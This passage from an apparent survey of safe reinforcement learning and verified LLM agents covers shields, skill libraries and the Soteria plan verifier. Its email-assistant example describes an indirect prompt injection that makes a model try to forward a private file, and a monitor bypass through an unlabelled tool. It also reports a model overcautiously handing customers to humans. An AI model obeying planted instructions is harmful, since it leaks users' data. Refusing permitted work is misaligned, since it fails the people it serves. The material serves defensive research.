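Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, in training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed one, and in the last two tests the agent performed about as well with it as with no shield. The difference was clearest at the river, where the robot with a fixed shield never became certain enough of the bridge's position to cross. The adaptive shield let it learn to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

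The aircraft test shows how the budget limits what an agent may conclude. The agent may make a gentler manoeuvre only when two independent signs indicate that the other aircraft is following the rules. Each sign is wrong about a rule-breaker with probability 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the budget of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, which is within it.

When Feng and colleagues raised the budget to 0.1 per episode for the train with the noisy sensor, the train crashed 124 times in at least 4,000 training episodes. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows failure in up to 10% of episodes at that setting. In several other tests, large budgets caused no crashes, so the bound can be very conservative. The statistics also have to be precise enough to be useful. On the single hill, a cruder probability inequality produced such loose bounds that the adaptive shield did no better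 than the fixed one.

Shielding took at most 15% of training time, far less than REVEL's search for new shields, because a person had already supplied the invariant and its proof. As with TempestPy, all the tests were simulations that matched the shield's assumptions.

### Choosing among models and learning new ones

An older method keeps several complete models instead of bounds on unknown quantities. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) defines a verification-preserving model update, which takes a model and its safety proof and returns a new model with a new proof. The agent starts with a set of models, each with a proof, and allows only actions that are safe under every model that is still plausible. It discards a model when observations contradict it.

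Suppose the train has one model for dry rails and one for wet rails. While both are plausible, it needs the 50.8 m calculated earlier before it may accelerate. Once it has ruled out wet rails, it needs only 40.75 m. Discarding a model never makes a safe action unsafe, just as tightening the bounds of an adaptive shield does not. But the proofs apply only if at least one model in the set is right, which would not be the case if the rails were icy and nobody had included a model for ice. Feng and colleagues note that their own method also handles noisy observations and a continuous range of models.

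An agent can also learn its model from scratch. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2023) presents SPICE, which learns a model of the environment during training and uses it to check the network's next action. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition that must hold now for a desired condition to hold later. Suppose the learned model predicts that a train travelling at 10 m/s with acceleration u will move 10 + u/2 metres in the next second. If the train must move no more than 10.3 metres in that time, the weakest precondition is u ≤ 0.6.

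SPICE works backwards over several future steps to find a condition that safe actions must meet, and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby one that meets it. In its tests, SPICE performed about as well as existing safe learning methods and had fewer safety violations. It did not rule out violations, because its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a model that the agent is still learning.

### The conflict between safety and exploration

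Learning a model takes data, and a cautious shield may prevent the agent from collecting it. The early adaptive shield in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) avoided much of this problem because it overrode a traffic-light controller that was already running. The method estimates from observation how likely each change in the queues is, and periodically computes a new shield from the updated estimates, so it can adapt to changes in traffic, such as those after a motorway accident. But it balances the junction's performance against a penalty for overriding the controller, so it optimizes behaviour and does not prove that accidents are impossible.

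Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study the conflict in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. The agent counts the outcomes as it trains and estimates these probabilities as intervals. In the standard setting, a model checker computes a new shield from the estimates every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally allows an action only if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%.

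Suppose an action's estimated risk of an accident is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it. The robust shield cannot distinguish an action that is known to be dangerous from one that the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent may never find out that the second is safe.

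To prevent this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. In two of the five test environments, an agent that explored only within the shield missed routes with higher rewards. The method gives up some safety during training to get a better shield later. That may be acceptable in a simulator or on a cheap robot, but not where one accident is intolerable.

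The guarantee has other limits. Only one of the paper's three estimation methods gives intervals that contain the true probabilities with a known level of confidence after finitely many observations, and the standard method does not. The method that does needs more data than the others and sometimes failed to produce precise enough intervals. The shield also ignores risk that the agent has already taken, so small risks can accumulate. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those close to the safest available.

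The experiments repeated each of 21 configurations 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities, and generally fewer than training without a shield. But the results depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. In one task, the agent chose between two long roads. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the more rewarding road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the other road and had no unsafe episodes.

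Changing the shield more often did not reliably make the agents safer. In the aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield changed every 250 episodes, but in 7.0% when it changed every 2,000. In a task near a gravity well, the rates were 0.0% at 250 episodes and 8.2% at 2,000. Robust shields were not always safer either. In the aircraft task, the agent gathered the most data about an imperfect route it had found early, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives looked more uncertain.

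### When the specification itself has to change

All these methods learn about the environment but keep the safety requirement fixed. Sometimes no agent can meet that requirement in the environment it faces. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent repair the specification in such cases.

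The first example is a pump in a mine. The specification has guarantees, which the controller must meet, and assumptions about the environment. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no defined behaviour.

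A monitor detects the violated assumption and pauses the agent. A program that learns logical rules then weakens the assumption until it is consistent with what happened. A synthesis tool checks whether a controller could still meet all the guarantees. If not, the program weakens the guarantees as well, and the tool computes a new shield. For the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane.

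Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is consistent with the observed events, that some controller can satisfy it, and that its assumptions and guarantees are no stronger than before. A specification with no guarantees would also meet these conditions, so they do not ensure that the repair keeps the most important guarantees. In the mine, dropping the ban on running the pump when methane is present would also have resolved the conflict, but it could have caused an explosion. The designer therefore has to specify which guarantees the repair must never change.

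In the simulated mine, agents with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees in every evaluation run. Agents with fixed shields failed once water and methane occurred together. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also succeeded, but its average reward was lower, at −1,018 compared with −765 for the learning agent.

The second test used Seaquest, the Atari submarine game. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and weakened the requirement to reach divers at depths that were no longer safe. After the repair, the submarine never ran out of oxygen. Agents with shields based on the old assumption almost always ran out, and their average reward was 59, compared with 76 for agents that had the repaired shield from the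 start.

The method can only react after an assumption has failed. Pausing an agent is easy in a game, but a moving train would need to stop safely while the repair runs, and it could only do so if the assumptions behind the stopping procedure still held.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

The most ambitious proposal for combining proof with learning is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

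The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and a utility function, such as expected future reward. While one part of the program acts in the environment, another searches systematically for a proof that

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the old code and searching on

When the agent finds a proof that switching to new code is better than keeping the old code, it switches. The value of keeping the old code includes every better rewrite that code might still find, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. In principle, this solves the problem of new programs, since every new version comes with its own proof. But the proof applies only to the world its axioms describe, just as a shield's guarantee applies only to its world model.

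Such proofs are very hard to find. The train's proof only has to show that one inequality still holds after one control cycle, and by induction it then holds after every later cycle. The Gödel machine's proof has to compare the entire futures of two versions of its code, including any changes either version might later make to itself. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length. And by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore have to pass up real improvements because it can't prove them. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the proof with tests of each new version on programming tasks.

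No algorithm can correctly decide whether every skill is safe, even when the safety property is simple. For any program P that never touches the fridge, we can write a skill that runs P, then opens the fridge and walks away. This skill breaks the kitchen rule if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that correctly judged every skill could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

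This limit does not apply if the agent may only write programs of a simpler kind, because it concerns algorithms that must give the right answer for every program in a general-purpose language. The apple skill loops over a fixed list of places and branches on a finite number of predicates, so a verifier with a finite world model can check every case. The controllers of Feng and colleagues contain no loops. If the unknowns are also plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can decide every proof obligation. The train with constant θ and φ meets these conditions, but proofs about the train on an unknown slope may need a person's help.

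Restrictions can also make a decidable problem tractable. Georgescu and colleagues write their specifications in GR(1), a fragment of linear temporal logic for which a tool can build a controller in polynomial time. For the full logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

Restricting the skill language rules out some useful skills. For example, "Keep looking until you find the apple" needs an unbounded loop, so the agent would have to save a version that stops after a fixed number of attempts. If a language model may write skills in unrestricted Python, the symbolic executor can still require a proof before running them, but it will then have to reject some safe skills.

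## Experiments on agents that turn experience into programs

The agents in this section only test the skills they save, although an executor could require a proof for each new skill. Their experiments mainly measure capability, namely whether an agent does better when it turns its exploration into programs and whether it keeps its old abilities as it adds new ones.

The idea of turning experience into programs is older than language-model agents. DreamCoder (Ellis and colleagues, 2021) solved small programming problems and added the fragments its solutions had in common to a library for later problems. A neural network learned to guess which parts of the library a new problem would need. SPOTTER (Tufts University, 2021) explores by reinforcement learning when its symbolic planner cannot reach a goal, and turns what works into a new rule for the planner. Voyager (2023) brought the skill library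 to large language models. It plays Minecraft by writing code and saves the code that works for later use. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this code calls a ready-made interface, so Voyager never has to learn low-level control.

### From recorded runs to a program

A skill in NSI, the method behind the kitchen example, has three parts: parameters, such as the type of object to find, a grounding module, for which NSI uses a language model, and a workflow graph, which an interpreter runs. A language model writes the graph from these types of node:

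- **DataOp** looks up an object in the current facts and stores it in a variable.
- **CheckOp** tests a condition and branches.
- **LoopOp** repeats steps for each item in a list.
- **PrimitiveOp** takes an action in the environment.
- **TerminalOp** ends the skill with success or failure, and gives a reason for a failure.

With these nodes, the apple skill looks roughly like this:

```
LoopOp       for each place in [fridge, countertop]:
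PrimitiveOp      go to place
CheckOp          if is_closed(place):
PrimitiveOp          open place
CheckOp          if place contains an item of type wanted:
DataOp               item = select_one(x, contains(place, x)

and is_type(x, wanted))
PrimitiveOp          take item from place
TerminalOp           success
TerminalOp   failure: found no item of type wanted
```

Because "wanted" is a parameter, the same program can also look for a mug.

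NSI learns such graphs from records of successful runs, which a language model first cuts into sub-goals. It is often impossible to put a household or a web shop back into an earlier state, so NSI tests a candidate program on the recorded states instead of running it in the environment. A program covers a recorded state if, when started there, every action it takes matches the recorded one. NSI looks for the program π that maximizes

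Σ |R(π, τ)| − λ|π|

The sum is over the recorded runs τ, and R(π, τ) is the set of states in run τ that π covers. The program's complexity is |π|, and λ sets the weight of the complexity penalty. Without this penalty, a program could get a perfect score by storing each run as a separate branch.

Searching all possible programs would take too long, so NSI starts with one program per run. Whenever the program fails to cover a state in its run, the language model revises it, usually by adding a branch. A single run can show that a door needs opening only if it is closed, because the program must also give the right action from the later states, when the door is already open.

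NSI then merges these programs. It repeatedly picks the run that the current program covers worst and merges that run's program into it. Suppose the robot opened a closed fridge in one run and found the fridge already open in another. The merged program gets a CheckOp that tests is_closed(fridge). The language model can also replace a fixed name with a parameter or fold repeated steps into a loop. NSI accepts the new version only if it covers every recorded state that the old version covered and at least one more:

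R(old) ⊂ R(new)

However often NSI merges, the program still handles every recorded state it once handled. This guarantee covers only recorded states, and it assumes that the grounding was correct and the recorded actions were good.

Once the agent is in use, NSI also adds successful recoveries to the program as tentative branches. The language model plans each recovery using the reason the failure node returns, such as is_closed(fridge). Shao and colleagues state the coverage rule only for merging recorded runs, so it may not protect the program when NSI adds these branches.

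### How much the programs helped

Shao and colleagues' base model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, two years before their paper appeared. ALFWorld, the text-based household, had 134 test tasks, and NSI started from two recorded runs for each of six task types. In WebShop, where the agent buys a product that fits a description, NSI started from one recorded purchase. TextCraft consists of 200 Minecraft crafting tasks that require intermediate items, and NSI started from three simple examples.

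The table compares NSI with three other methods. ReAct is plain prompting, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Agent Skill Induction (ASI) saves linear scripts, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves workflows as text.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 85.8% | 20.0% | 62.0% |
| ASI | 70.6% | 7.5% | 77.8% |
| AWM, no online learning | 88.6% | 32.2% | 66.3% |
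| AWM | 91.3% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| NSI, no online learning | 93.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| NSI | 98.0% | 44.5% | 95.2% |

Saving code does not help by itself. ASI did worse than plain prompting on two of the three benchmarks. Shao and colleagues attribute this result to scripts that cannot branch. For example, a script that opens the fridge and takes the apple has no next step if there is no apple in the fridge.

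Online learning accounts for much of NSI's lead. It added 4.5 points on ALFWorld, 14 on WebShop and almost 17 on TextCraft, and ReAct has no comparable mechanism. When neither NSI nor AWM learned online, NSI did better on ALFWorld and TextCraft, but its programs did no better than AWM's text on WebShop.

The programs helped most on long tasks. Each skill carried out about 7.4 actions on average, so the language model had fewer decisions to make. None of the baselines succeeded on tasks that took more than 22 steps, while NSI succeeded on some that took about 50.

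### Which parts of a skill to turn into code

*Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillCompiler, which turns only part of a skill into code. It splits the skill into small operations and gives each one a contract that lists its inputs, outputs, preconditions, expected effects and a way to check those effects. An operation becomes a program only if all of these are explicit and the procedure is clear. In a kitchen task, opening a closed container would become a program, while guessing where someone left an apple would stay with the language model.

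SkillCompiler tests each new program in a separate copy of the environment and stores it if it passes. When a task fails, SkillCompiler compares each operation with its contract and revises only the operations that violated their contracts. A later skill can reuse a stored program if the program's contract fits. If several programs fit, the language model chooses among them.

Yang and colleagues tested this with six recent models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 98.3% of tasks, compared with 79.6% without skills and 93.5% with the best competing method. The agent was also more consistent. When it repeated each task three times with its skills frozen, only 3% of the tasks had both successes and failures.

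Across four question-answering benchmarks, SkillCompiler's average score was 6.0 to 11.9 points above that of the best competitor, depending on the model. A large part of this lead comes from LiveMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematical reasoning, and that result is hard to interpret. The six models scored between 26% and 42% on it without skills, and between 76% and 78% with SkillCompiler. With Gemini-3.8-Flash, SkillCompiler made an average of 0.45 model calls per question, so it must have answered at least 55% of the questions without using the language model.

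Programs learned from 60 training questions are unlikely to be able to do advanced mathematics on their own. They may instead have picked up a regularity in how the questions are written. According to the paper, the programs had no access to hidden answers or to lookup tables of task identities, but that would not rule this out. Without LiveMath, the lead over the best competitor falls to between 2.4 and 7.2 points.

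In one of the paper's ablations, removing programs lowered SkillCompiler's success rate on ALFWorld from 98.3% to 53.5%. The model alone achieved 79.6% with no skills, so the rest of the system seems to hinder the model when it has no programs to run. Comparing the full system with the model alone therefore gives a better idea of what the system adds than this ablation does.

SCALAR instead describes each skill symbolically and uses a neural network to carry it out. A language model reads a game's manual and writes down what each skill requires, achieves and uses up. To make an iron pickaxe, for example, the agent needs a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, iron and coal. A planner puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a network for each one.

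The language model's first descriptions are often wrong. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game, its description listed 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron as necessary for mining a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. SCALAR therefore gives the language model the first successful runs and uses it to correct the description. The model needs the whole run because the start and end alone can be misleading. If a recipe needs three pieces of iron and the plan supplies two, the agent may still succeed in the rare runs where it finds a third on the way. The start and end of those runs would suggest that two pieces are enough.

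SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of evaluation episodes, compared with 46.9% for the best standard learning method. Without the corrections, it collected one in 67.3%. In the full version of Craftax, it reached the Gnomish Mines, one of the deepest goals, in 9.1% of episodes, while none of the baselines got there. But it entered the dungeon, an easier goal, in only 58.4% of episodes, compared with up to 96.5% for the baselines. It had trained only the skills that its plans required, so it had less practice at fighting.

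Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after training. When an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, the success rate fell to 5.4%. It recovered to 86.1% once SCALAR could correct its description from new runs. The agent can repair an outdated world model, but only after acting on it, which is a problem if a single mistake would be serious.

### Skills that correct the next action

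*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents HASP, in which the network chooses the actions and saved programs correct them. Each program has two functions. `should_activate` checks the current state and the agent's proposed action, and returns whether the program should step in. `intervene` replaces the action or adds a note to the model's context. For example, if the agent is about to give a final answer too early, a program can make it read a source first.

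These programs occupy the same place in the loop as a shield, but they come from patterns in past failures and offer no proof.

Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. On three web-search benchmarks, the programs raised its average accuracy from 31.2% to 51.0%, and to 56.2% when a teacher model chose among the programs that might apply. An agent that received skills only as text in its prompt scored 20.5%. The programs helped much less in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.9%. In coding, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 63.4%, but the model scored 60.8% without the agent loop.

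About 65% of the interventions changed the action itself. Many of them stopped the agent from answering too early and made it search again.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The systems described so far save procedures, but Schema saves a world model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (*Schema*, 2026) tested it mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time, with 100% as the human baseline.

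In Schema, a language model writes a program P that predicts what the next action will do:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the current observation, aₜ the action, zₜ what the program stores from earlier steps and ôₜ₊₁ the predicted next observation. The program also includes the grounding, since it has to identify objects in a grid of colours.

The agent tests P by replaying the full record of the game through it. Schema lists every wrong prediction, and the agent revises P to correct them. The agent can then search inside P, without using moves in the game, for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. When the agent carries out the plan, Schema compares each result with the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

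The table gives scores on the 25 public games. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, let the model keep notes and run code.

| Base model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
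| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the benchmark's basic harness, which has no tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. The models could also have written a simulator in the coding harnesses, so Schema's advantage comes from how it organizes testing, planning and acting.

Zeng and colleagues removed one component of Schema at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the agent described the rules in prose, to 62.3% without the replay test and to 59.2% without planning. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when Schema did not compare results with predictions during a plan. In that version, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

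That comparison addresses a weakness of the proofs in the earlier sections, which don't cover cases where the world model is wrong. Schema can detect an error in its model only after an action has revealed it. The replay test has a similar limit, because a program can match all past events and still predict future ones incorrectly.

### Forgetting in a growing library

Training a network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before. Adding a program to a library leaves the existing code intact, but the agent can still lose an ability if it edits a program that it also needs elsewhere, or if it starts choosing the wrong program.

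Zeng and colleagues describe a bad edit in a game with movable mirrors. An agent without the replay test revised its program to identify the active piece. The revised program predicted the current level better, but its agreement with the full history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the replay test, the agent's final program reproduced 99.6% of the history. When NSI merges runs, its coverage rule gives similar protection.

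Testing programs matters more when skills share code. Across three libraries that SkillCompiler learned for ALFWorld, 19 of the 35 programs in use served more than one skill. SkillCompiler retests a program after changing it.

HASP provides the clearest evidence that growing a library can hurt an agent's performance. Its agent scored 59.3% on web search after training with a fixed library. When the library grew without any filter, the score was 36.3%, 23 points lower. It was 48.8% when new programs only had to run without errors, and 47.2% when they only had to pass a teacher model's review. With both filters, the score was 60.3%, one point higher than with the fixed library.

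Worse selection may not explain the whole loss. HASP also trained the network on runs that the programs had corrected, so bad programs could do harm through this training too. With another training method, the score fell from 62.5% to 56.7% when the library grew, even with both filters. HASP applies a stricter standard to programs that address a new category of failure, because each new category makes selection harder on every later question.

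*Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma et al., 2026) keeps its library of text skills small by removing those that score poorly. This makes selection easier, but it is also deliberate forgetting. A skill that matters only in rare emergencies could have little chance to earn a good score.

Forgetting is harder to avoid when the skills are neural networks. SCALAR's skills share some layers, and Zabounidis and colleagues say earlier skills get worse unless they keep training alongside the new one. SCALAR therefore retrains every skill the new one builds on. This preserves their performance but changes their weights, so any proof about an old network would need to be redone.

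A long run of Schema on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, provides some evidence that programs can preserve knowledge. After about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that its character slides on ice until something stops it. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted. By then, the system had compressed the agent's context at least 20 times. After about 20,000 actions, the agent's program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept its model in prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

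This result comes from one rule in one run, and none of these experiments shows what happens in a library of hundreds or thousands of skills. In its ALFWorld tests, SkillCompiler used only 10 to 14 saved programs per library, and it froze each library before testing. A stronger test would let a library grow for months and then retest the agent on the first tasks.

### Whether stronger models still need explicit structure

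A sceptic could argue that these programs make up for weaknesses that better models will not have. NSI and HASP achieved their gains with old models, and general models have improved quickly on the kind of task Schema was built for. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider.

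On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point gap shows that the software around a model can still greatly affect its score. But it does not show that the model needs an explicit program, because managing context is different from testing and searching a world model. Astra may work out the rules in its own reasoning once it can keep track of its earlier observations.

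Schema's 99.2% is not directly comparable with these scores because it comes from the public games, while the foundation tested Astra on unpublished games.

Two other experiments used Astra with and without Schema. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules, and Zeng and colleagues used its 21 public games. The table shows how many games Astra won at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
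|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

Schema's lead shrank from eight games to two as the model reasoned more, which fits the sceptic's view. However, the lead shrank partly because Schema could not win more than 21 games. On MazeBench, which takes much longer, Schema had collected 30 gems and Astra in the Codex harness had collected 23 after the same number of actions. With so few runs, this difference could partly be luck.

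HASP provides evidence that training can make some programs unnecessary. After training on corrected runs, the network no longer triggered the programs for failed retrieval in any case where it had done so before. The program that splits a complex question into parts mostly remained in use.

So the sceptic is probably right about some short tasks, and the case for explicit programs is stronger on long ones. Programs are also useful for reasons other than capability, because engineers can replay them on old data, search them for bad outcomes or check them against a rule.

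### What the admission tests leave out

Before these systems keep a new skill or world model, they test whether it helps with the task or predicts the environment correctly, but none of them checks it for harm. SCALAR accepts an intermediate skill once it succeeds 30% of the time. Skill-Pro uses the rewards from earlier runs to estimate whether a revised skill would do better.

The apple skill that leaves the fridge open could pass all of these tests. If the door stayed open in the recorded runs, NSI would count it as a success when the program also left it open. SkillCompiler would detect the problem only if the skill's contract mentioned the door. SCALAR checks that a skill achieves its intended effects, but not that its listed costs are right. During training, it penalizes a side effect only if that makes a later skill fail, so it would penalize the open fridge only if a later skill needed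 the door closed. Schema could correctly predict that the door would stay open and still choose that plan, because it searches for a plan that reaches the goal.

A designer could add the kitchen rule to a SkillCompiler contract, and the system would test that the program follows the rule before saving it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a test establishes correctness only for the inputs and states it covers. The test would not replace a shield while the agent runs. Experiments on the harm that saved skills cause have to measure that harm separately from task success.

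## Experiments on checking an agent's plans and actions before they run

An agent that books flights or answers a company's email acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up a reservation or sending a message. No equations of motion describe these tools, so the world model is at best a list of what each tool requires and returns. The specification is a policy, often a document written for human staff.

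A designer can still check what a language model proposes before it takes effect. One way is to verify the whole plan before the agent calls any tool, which covers every branch but requires a plan in advance. A runtime monitor needs no plan, because it compares each call with the policy when the agent makes it, but it can't predict what the agent will do next. A designer can also have the interpreter label each piece of data and restrict where data with each label may go.

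### One rule, checked in three ways

Suppose a company's email assistant must follow this rule: after reading a private record, send nothing outside the organisation. In linear temporal logic, the rule reads:

G(read_private → G ¬send_outside)

An automaton with two states is enough to enforce it:

| State | Agent reads a private record | Agent sends something outside | Agent does anything else |
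|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Go to Restricted | Stay in Open | Stay in Open |
| Restricted | Stay in Restricted | Forbidden | Stay in Restricted |

A supplier asks whom to contact now, and the assistant proposes this plan:

```
record = read_record("Ortiz")
if record.contract_ended:
    send_email(supplier, "Please write to Kim from now on.")
else:
    send_email(manager, "Ortiz is still the contact.")
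```

A verifier runs the automaton along both branches. If the contract has ended, the plan reaches Restricted and then sends an email outside, so the verifier rejects it before the assistant opens the record. The assistant could instead find the new contact in the public staff directory.

Now suppose the plan is only to read the record and email the manager. This plan passes, but the record contains a planted instruction to forward the file to an outside address, and the language model follows it. Hiding instructions in data that the agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. When the model proposes the outside email, the automaton is in the Restricted state, so the monitor blocks the call.

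The monitor can also miss a violation. Suppose the assistant calls search_notes instead of read_record and gets an excerpt from the same private file. If nobody has marked search_notes as a source of private data, the automaton stays in Open and the monitor lets the excerpt go to the supplier. The monitor applies the rule correctly, but its record doesn't show that the assistant has read private data.

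The automaton also blocks harmless messages, since an assistant that has read one private file can no longer order lunch from a restaurant. Labeling data avoids this. If the interpreter marks the record and everything the program computes from it as private, it can stop marked text from leaving and still allow the lunch order. However, an interpreter that labels only text enforces a slightly different rule and can miss leaks. In the plan above, it would let through the email to the supplier, which contains no private text but reveals that Ortiz's contract has ended, because the program sends it only in that case.

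### Soteria: proving a plan before calling any tool

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a proof about the plan with a monitor. To set up their system, Soteria, for a new domain, a language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of formal statement. A tool contract gives the conditions that a call must meet and what the tool then guarantees. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification is a formula about the whole sequence of calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it:

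∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Each call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned "true". Under the rule about private records, the agent could not send an outside message after reading a private record.

People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

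For each request, a language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are the stages of a procedure and whose edges are tool calls. Each edge can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may follow that edge. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation and works out how long ago the customer booked it. The plan cancels the reservation if it was booked within the past 24 hours and refuses otherwise. This plan is wrong because it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

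To find such errors, Soteria computes a formula Σ(s) for each stage s, which describes every combination of values that the plan's variables could have there. This resembles the path condition in King's path-based symbolic execution, except that where two paths meet, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". It then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to prove three properties:

- **Contracts.** Every call meets its tool's precondition P. If g is the guard on the call, this means Σ(s) ∧ g → P.
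- **Progress.** Every stage is reachable, and at least one of its guards is always true: Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
- **Policy.** Every policy formula is true at the end of every path. For this, the proof keeps a log of the calls along each path and tracks which results each variable depends on.

For the faulty plan, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. Soteria sends the error back to the planner, which can retry up to eight times. Plans may not contain loops, so the number of possible paths is finite.

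Common procedures such as a refund become sub-plans with their own contracts, and the proof of a larger plan uses only those contracts. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria fully verified 65 of the 68 plans that used sub-plans, compared with 38 of the 60 that didn't.

The language model that carries out a verified plan may depart from it. The model receives the remaining steps as a flowchart but can call any tool. Before each call, the monitor adds the call to the record of past calls and evaluates the policy formulas. If the call would make a formula false, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason, and the model can use the flowchart to find another way. When the planner runs out of retries, the agent works from a partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the remaining checks.

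Blocking actions cannot enforce every rule. In one benchmark, the agent must read a file back after writing it, and it breaks this rule by skipping the read, so there is no action to block. Soteria therefore proves that every successful path includes that read, and checks for unmet obligations at the end of the task.

### What Soteria achieved

The tests covered 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 43 Toolathlon tasks involving files and documents. The table shows results for two of the four base models. A task counts as a safe success only if the agent completes it without breaking any formula. Soteria had no violations with any model.

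| Model and test | Completed, no guardrail | Safe successes, no guardrail | Safe successes, AgentSpec | Safe successes, Soteria | Violations, no guardrail | Violations, AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | 34 | 30 |
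| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 42 | 8 |

The monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations. The lack of violations therefore shows that the monitor works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the formulas capture the policy.

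The gain in completed tasks is more informative. In retail, much of it came from correcting Opus's excessive caution. Without a guardrail, Opus made the change the customer needed in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it often handed the customer to a human after looking everything up. A plan that named the next step fixed this. On Toolathlon, however, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail and only 8 with Soteria. Most of those 13 involved a violation, so Soteria still had more safe successes.

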